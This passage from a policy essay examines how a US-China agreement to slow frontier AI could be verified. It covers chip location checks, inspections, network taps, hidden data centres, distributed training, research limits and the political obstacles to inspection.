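Signal delay offers a cheaper check between visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is nearer 1,000. The owner can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so a chip can't seem closer than it is unless someone extracts its key and puts it in another machine near the server. For export control, it may be enough to know that a chip is in Malaysia and not in China. Inspectors checking a US-China agreement would have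 to place it in a particular building, so they would need their own servers close by.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. Of the ten they assessed, they rated three as highly effective: on-site inspections, delay measurements, and random demands that a customer send back particular chips at short notice. They would use delay measurements first and send inspectors if something looks wrong. Delay measurements provide little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

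Inspectors can be fooled too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly shipped servers to China illegally and showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A state could deceive inspectors more convincingly, so they would at least have to switch the machines on.

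The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, was written to require location checks on advanced chips before export. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that lets customers see where their chips are, based partly on the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. A customer who wants to hide a chip can presumably leave the software off. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still classed delay measurement as a method that export controllers did not use.

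### When neither side trusts the other's chips

The Chinese government distrusts this kind of technology. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia answered that its products had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them. China is also replacing American chips with its own, and US officials would have as little reason to trust a Huawei chip's log as Chinese officials have to trust an Nvidia chip's.

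The usual reply is to put the verification hardware outside the AI chip, in simple devices that both sides have examined. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree on one open design, watch its manufacture, and take random samples apart to check for additions. If someone had doctored 1% of the devices, dismantling 300 would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The inspected party could keep the devices off the internet and let inspectors read them only on its premises, under supervision.

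*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design that is meant to work without any processor that both sides have to trust. A tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world records the traffic and passes on only hashes of it. Inspectors can later ask for the data behind some of the hashes and re-run the work in a separate cluster. If they re-run enough of it, an owner would also struggle to smuggle out a newly trained model disguised as answers to customers.

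This reply answers much of the objection, because a small device with one function is far easier to vet than a processor with tens of billions of transistors. But a tap at the edge of the building records nothing of a training run that stays inside, so inspectors would still need power sensors or taps between the servers. They may also still need foreign chips, because re-running a job exactly requires chips of the same type. American inspectors would then be running their checks on Huawei hardware that might have a back door. They could instead translate the program for chips they trust and accept an approximate match. They could also imitate the foreign chip in software, but one of Baker and colleagues' interviewees said this would be about 10,000 times as expensive. Finally, no device attached to a known chip can find hidden computing capacity.

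### What engineers were testing in 2026

In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) described the people working on verification as "a small group of engineers", but the field is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss methods from zero-knowledge proofs to analog sensors.

Two companies are now testing verification equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware firm's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200s, the successor to the H100. The pilot uses the DiFR test to compare re-run answers with the originals. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on wiping chips' memory. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster and lets a government-funded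 team attack it. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including failures. This is the kind of evidence the field has lacked most, although a cooperative laboratory is a much easier setting than a data centre run by a hostile government.

Much of the new work is on inference-only verification, in which inspectors would confirm that monitored chips do nothing except run approved models. This suits a deal that stops all training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports this research but warns against staking most of the field's technical and political effort on it. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but governments may find a deal that allows some training easier to sign.

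Chinese scholars have also joined the discussion. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, has twelve Chinese and Western authors, including Wang Dong, Lu Chuanying and Jeffrey Ding. They discuss how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They also consider how the two countries could develop tools that both trust, which matters because a device that Chinese engineers first saw during treaty talks would probably meet the same suspicion as the H20. They regard some of the methods as more mature than others, and expect that finding arrangements both sides can accept will require further research, tests and talks with officials and companies.

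## The case that checks would fail or come too late

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing email, and an inspector in the building would see no difference. Dodge and Hochberg also expect a treaty to bind only one side, because American law would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party let its own companies ignore it. They propose instead to deny China chips, tools, cloud access and skilled staff, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

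The phishing example counts against a treaty on how people use models. It has less force against a limit on training, which occupies many chips for weeks. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors couldn't check computing time either, but they don't discuss network taps, power sensors or re-running. Their best evidence is that today's export controls leak. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers whose destination they had allegedly misrepresented to the sellers, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. The policy that Dodge and Hochberg prefer would have to stop the same leaks. (They disclose that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote this part of the article, with their editing.)

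More damaging objections come from people who would like verification to work.

### Data centres that nobody declares

Taps, sensors and registers only work if inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten found that how small a data centre must be to escape outsiders' notice depends mostly on its cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, but it gives off about 10 megawatts of heat through large chillers or rows of cooling towers. Few buildings that small have a cooling tower, so the site stands out on a satellite image. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

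Test results for Joshua Clymer's classifier, which looks for data centres in satellite images, fit this pattern. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 megawatts and the sample contained none between 3.2 and 10, so the method may start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

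Electricity records have a similar limit, because small data centres are hard to tell apart from ordinary businesses by their power use. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to visit. But it has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of businesses use that much power.

The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s would take to reach various limits. At a peak of 10^15 operations a second each, 10,000 H100s would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^26 operations. At 40% of peak, which the table assumes, they would take about 290 days.

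| Hidden H100s | Visible signs, if nobody disguises them | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Large chillers or cooling towers | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Industrial-scale cooling, about 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

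A government that wanted to hide a cluster would disguise it, for example by putting it beside a steelworks that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the largest of these difficult to conceal. They warn that researchers have barely studied concealment.

Sales records set a rough ceiling on what anyone could hide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could reach 10^27 FLOP in a month, but they would draw about a gigawatt, so a cheat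 would have to scatter them to keep them hidden. Epoch AI identified the owners of most chips but the sites of only 15%, although it was looking only for large sites.

The usual reply is that governments can find more than researchers who rely on public data. Intelligence agencies have sharper images, intercepts and informants, and a site with 10,000 chips needs builders, electricians and engineers who might talk. An Iranian exile group publicly exposed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before it was operating. Regular inspections would help less in finding hidden chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That may well be true at sites that have inspectors, but a secret site would have none.

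Tracking new chips would at least stop the hidden stock from growing, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today. The remaining disagreement is about how well agencies can search. Each government could test that at home by having one agency hide clusters of known size and another look for them.

### When less computing is enough

Hidden clusters become more dangerous as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that gains in algorithmic efficiency cut the computing needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. If that continues,

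computing needed after t years = computing needed today / 6^t

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. A cheater who now needs about 8,000 H100s for a year would then need about 220, which fit in three containers.

The higher proposed limits on training compute already appear too loose. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Aguirre and Miotti et al. both propose a ban at 10^27, which would have allowed all of these models with a factor of ten to spare, although both proposals would require a licence above 10^25. Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates of training compute had typically been too high, which would make compliance harder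 to judge from outside. But he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit would not be pointless.

Improvement may also be slower for a cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations differ between small and large scale. An efficiency gain that a leading company measures on a huge run may not help someone with 220 chips. If the agreement also stopped most large experiments, the sixfold trend would presumably slow.

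The parties could keep lowering the limit, but this would make violations harder to detect. If they lowered it sixfold every year, a ban that started at 10^26 FLOP would reach 10^24 after about two and a half years, and one that started at 10^27 would get there in less than four. At that level, a cheat would need only eighty chips, which satellites would not find. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues starts at the low end and has a similar gap. It bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP but lets anyone keep 16 H100s, which could reach that limit in about six months.

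Training spread over many small sites makes detection even harder. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps between updates, instead of sending one after every step. This reduced communication about 500-fold in experiments. Even the 200-gigabyte update of a model with 100 billion weights takes less than three minutes to send on a 10-gigabit-per-second line, so a site that sends one every few hours loses little time.

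The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run showed that the approach works at about a sixteenth of the lowest compute threshold proposed for a ban.

If the method lost no speed at larger scale, ten hidden sites with 1,000 H100s each could reach 10^26 FLOP in 290 days without any cooling towers. Five owners of exempt 16-chip sets could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. Public experiments with larger models would show how much speed a developer really loses. But cheats would also learn from them how to use the method, and Scher suggests that an agreement might have to prohibit research on such methods.

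A cheater can also get around a limit on training runs by improving a model without training it further. Many recent models give better answers if they reason for longer, so using more computing power when someone runs the model can partly replace training.

### Checking research as well as chips

If better methods can make a limit on computing ineffective, the parties might have to limit the research that produces them. Scher examines how inspectors could check this, leaving open which research to ban, and lists 28 candidate mechanisms. Eight are meant to expose or deter secret projects, twelve apply to declared laboratories, five apply to monitored chips, and three aim to stop capable models and methods from spreading. Whistleblower channels and interviews could start at once. Others, such as sting operations, polygraphs and rooms where personal devices are banned, would be hard to get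 accepted in any country.

Checks could miss AI research because it needs so little hardware. A 2025 study by Peter Barnett found that developers used less than the computing power of eight Nvidia H100 chips to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

However, people in the industry report that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need a bigger cluster to find out which of its ideas work. If it used a monitored cluster, inspectors could review the training code for undeclared methods. Scher considers this one of the most useful checks because it forces cheats to do their large training runs on hidden chips as well.

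People are the other weak point of a secret project. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter to frontier development, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. An illegal project would also struggle to recruit. Scher guesses informally that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Rewards could encourage staff to report violations, as they do in American finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer asylum to the informant's family, which a Chinese engineer would probably value more than money.

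All this changes if AI can do the experts' work, because a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there might be almost nobody to interview. This is no longer a remote possibility. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. As chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei can observe this directly.

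AI systems that do research would be easier to supervise than human researchers, provided they run on chips that inspectors know about. Inspectors could allow only approved models to run, or scan everything a model reads and writes for signs of forbidden research, which would be intolerable if done to people. Neither check works on a hidden server, and Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for research limits too.

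Knowing how much a shortage of computing power slows research would help show whether a ban on research can be checked. If good ideas usually need thousands of chips before anyone can trust them, a ban is partly checkable. Otherwise, checking would depend mainly on informants. Leading companies have records of how many chips their successful ideas took at each stage, and could show them to a neutral panel without revealing the ideas.

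Even if inspectors had good tools, governments might not want each other to use them. Scher warns that surveillance of researchers could serve political repression or leak secrets, and letting foreigners review research before publication would worry both countries' security services.

### What governments would accept as proof

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Some inspections were necessary because the instruments then available could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each was also an opportunity for espionage. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt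 each government could accept, rather than scientific findings.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks the same dispute over AI would keep getting worse. A country that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the other country then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the first country's fear of espionage. Better technology may not help, because software that recognises a forbidden training run in power and network data could also reveal how fast a laboratory works or which sites serve the military. Shih and colleagues are more hopeful that verification could allow more US-China cooperation. Both views could be right, depending on how much a particular check reveals besides compliance.

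Daley therefore wants engineers to measure what each device leaks as well as what it detects, and to agree on which ways of cheating are realistic before negotiating positions become fixed. There is a precedent in the international group of scientific experts that spent two decades testing ideas later used in the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but people working on AI don't expect to have that long.

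Speed matters during the agreement as well, because a check that catches a forbidden run too late gives the other side, in Daley's phrase, "information, not a warning". Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection that the host may not refuse, though none ever has. The host can take up to 108 hours after the team lands to open the site. If a host used all that time under similar rules for AI, 10,000 hidden H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes three days, before inspectors got in. A run of 10^26 FLOP would still have more than nine months to go. The objection that detection would come too late is therefore very strong for a low limit and fairly weak for a high one, at least until better methods shorten the runs.

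Even if a violation is detected, the other parties have to respond to it. Dodge and Hochberg recall that between the wars, other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify a response. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on escalating consequences, from extra inspections to suspending access to each other's markets. The simplest penalty is for the injured side to resume its own training. That threat is believable because the injured side would lose little by carrying it out, but by then the violator has a head start.

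Pressure through trade or technology may work better before a deal than after it is broken. Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that Washington should threaten "throttling" to bring about an agreement. A similar threat could discourage cheating, as long as the United States still controlled something that China needed. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the Western advantage in chips and chipmaking tools has a half-life of five to ten years, so the threat would weaken while the agreement was in force.

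*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of relying on trust. But each government would still need enough confidence that the other was applying them too. Governments often sign arms control agreements without that assurance. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of these agreements have no oversight, and that independent verification has been declining for thirty years. An unverified AI agreement would therefore not be unusual, but it would do little to reassure a government that fears a secret race.

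Leaders of AI companies take verification with China seriously but would address it last. Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which he calls the key to making any promise to slow down verifiable. Democratic countries would then coordinate, and finally they would approach authoritarian governments "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The arrangement would be much harder between rivals, because Beijing would want people it trusted inside Anthropic, and Washington would want the same at DeepSeek. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and supported coordination with China while keeping export controls. That position may be sensible for the United States, but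 China would have to open its laboratories to a country that still refuses to sell it the best chips.

Governments were further from agreement in September, when Leicht and Singer (2026) reviewed their reactions in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* Trump had indicated that he was not interested in slowing development, and China's foreign ministry had called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". Both objected to slowing down at all, and neither addressed how a slowdown would be verified. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, described the science of verification as "nascent", but he expects that Beijing's answer could change as Chinese companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.
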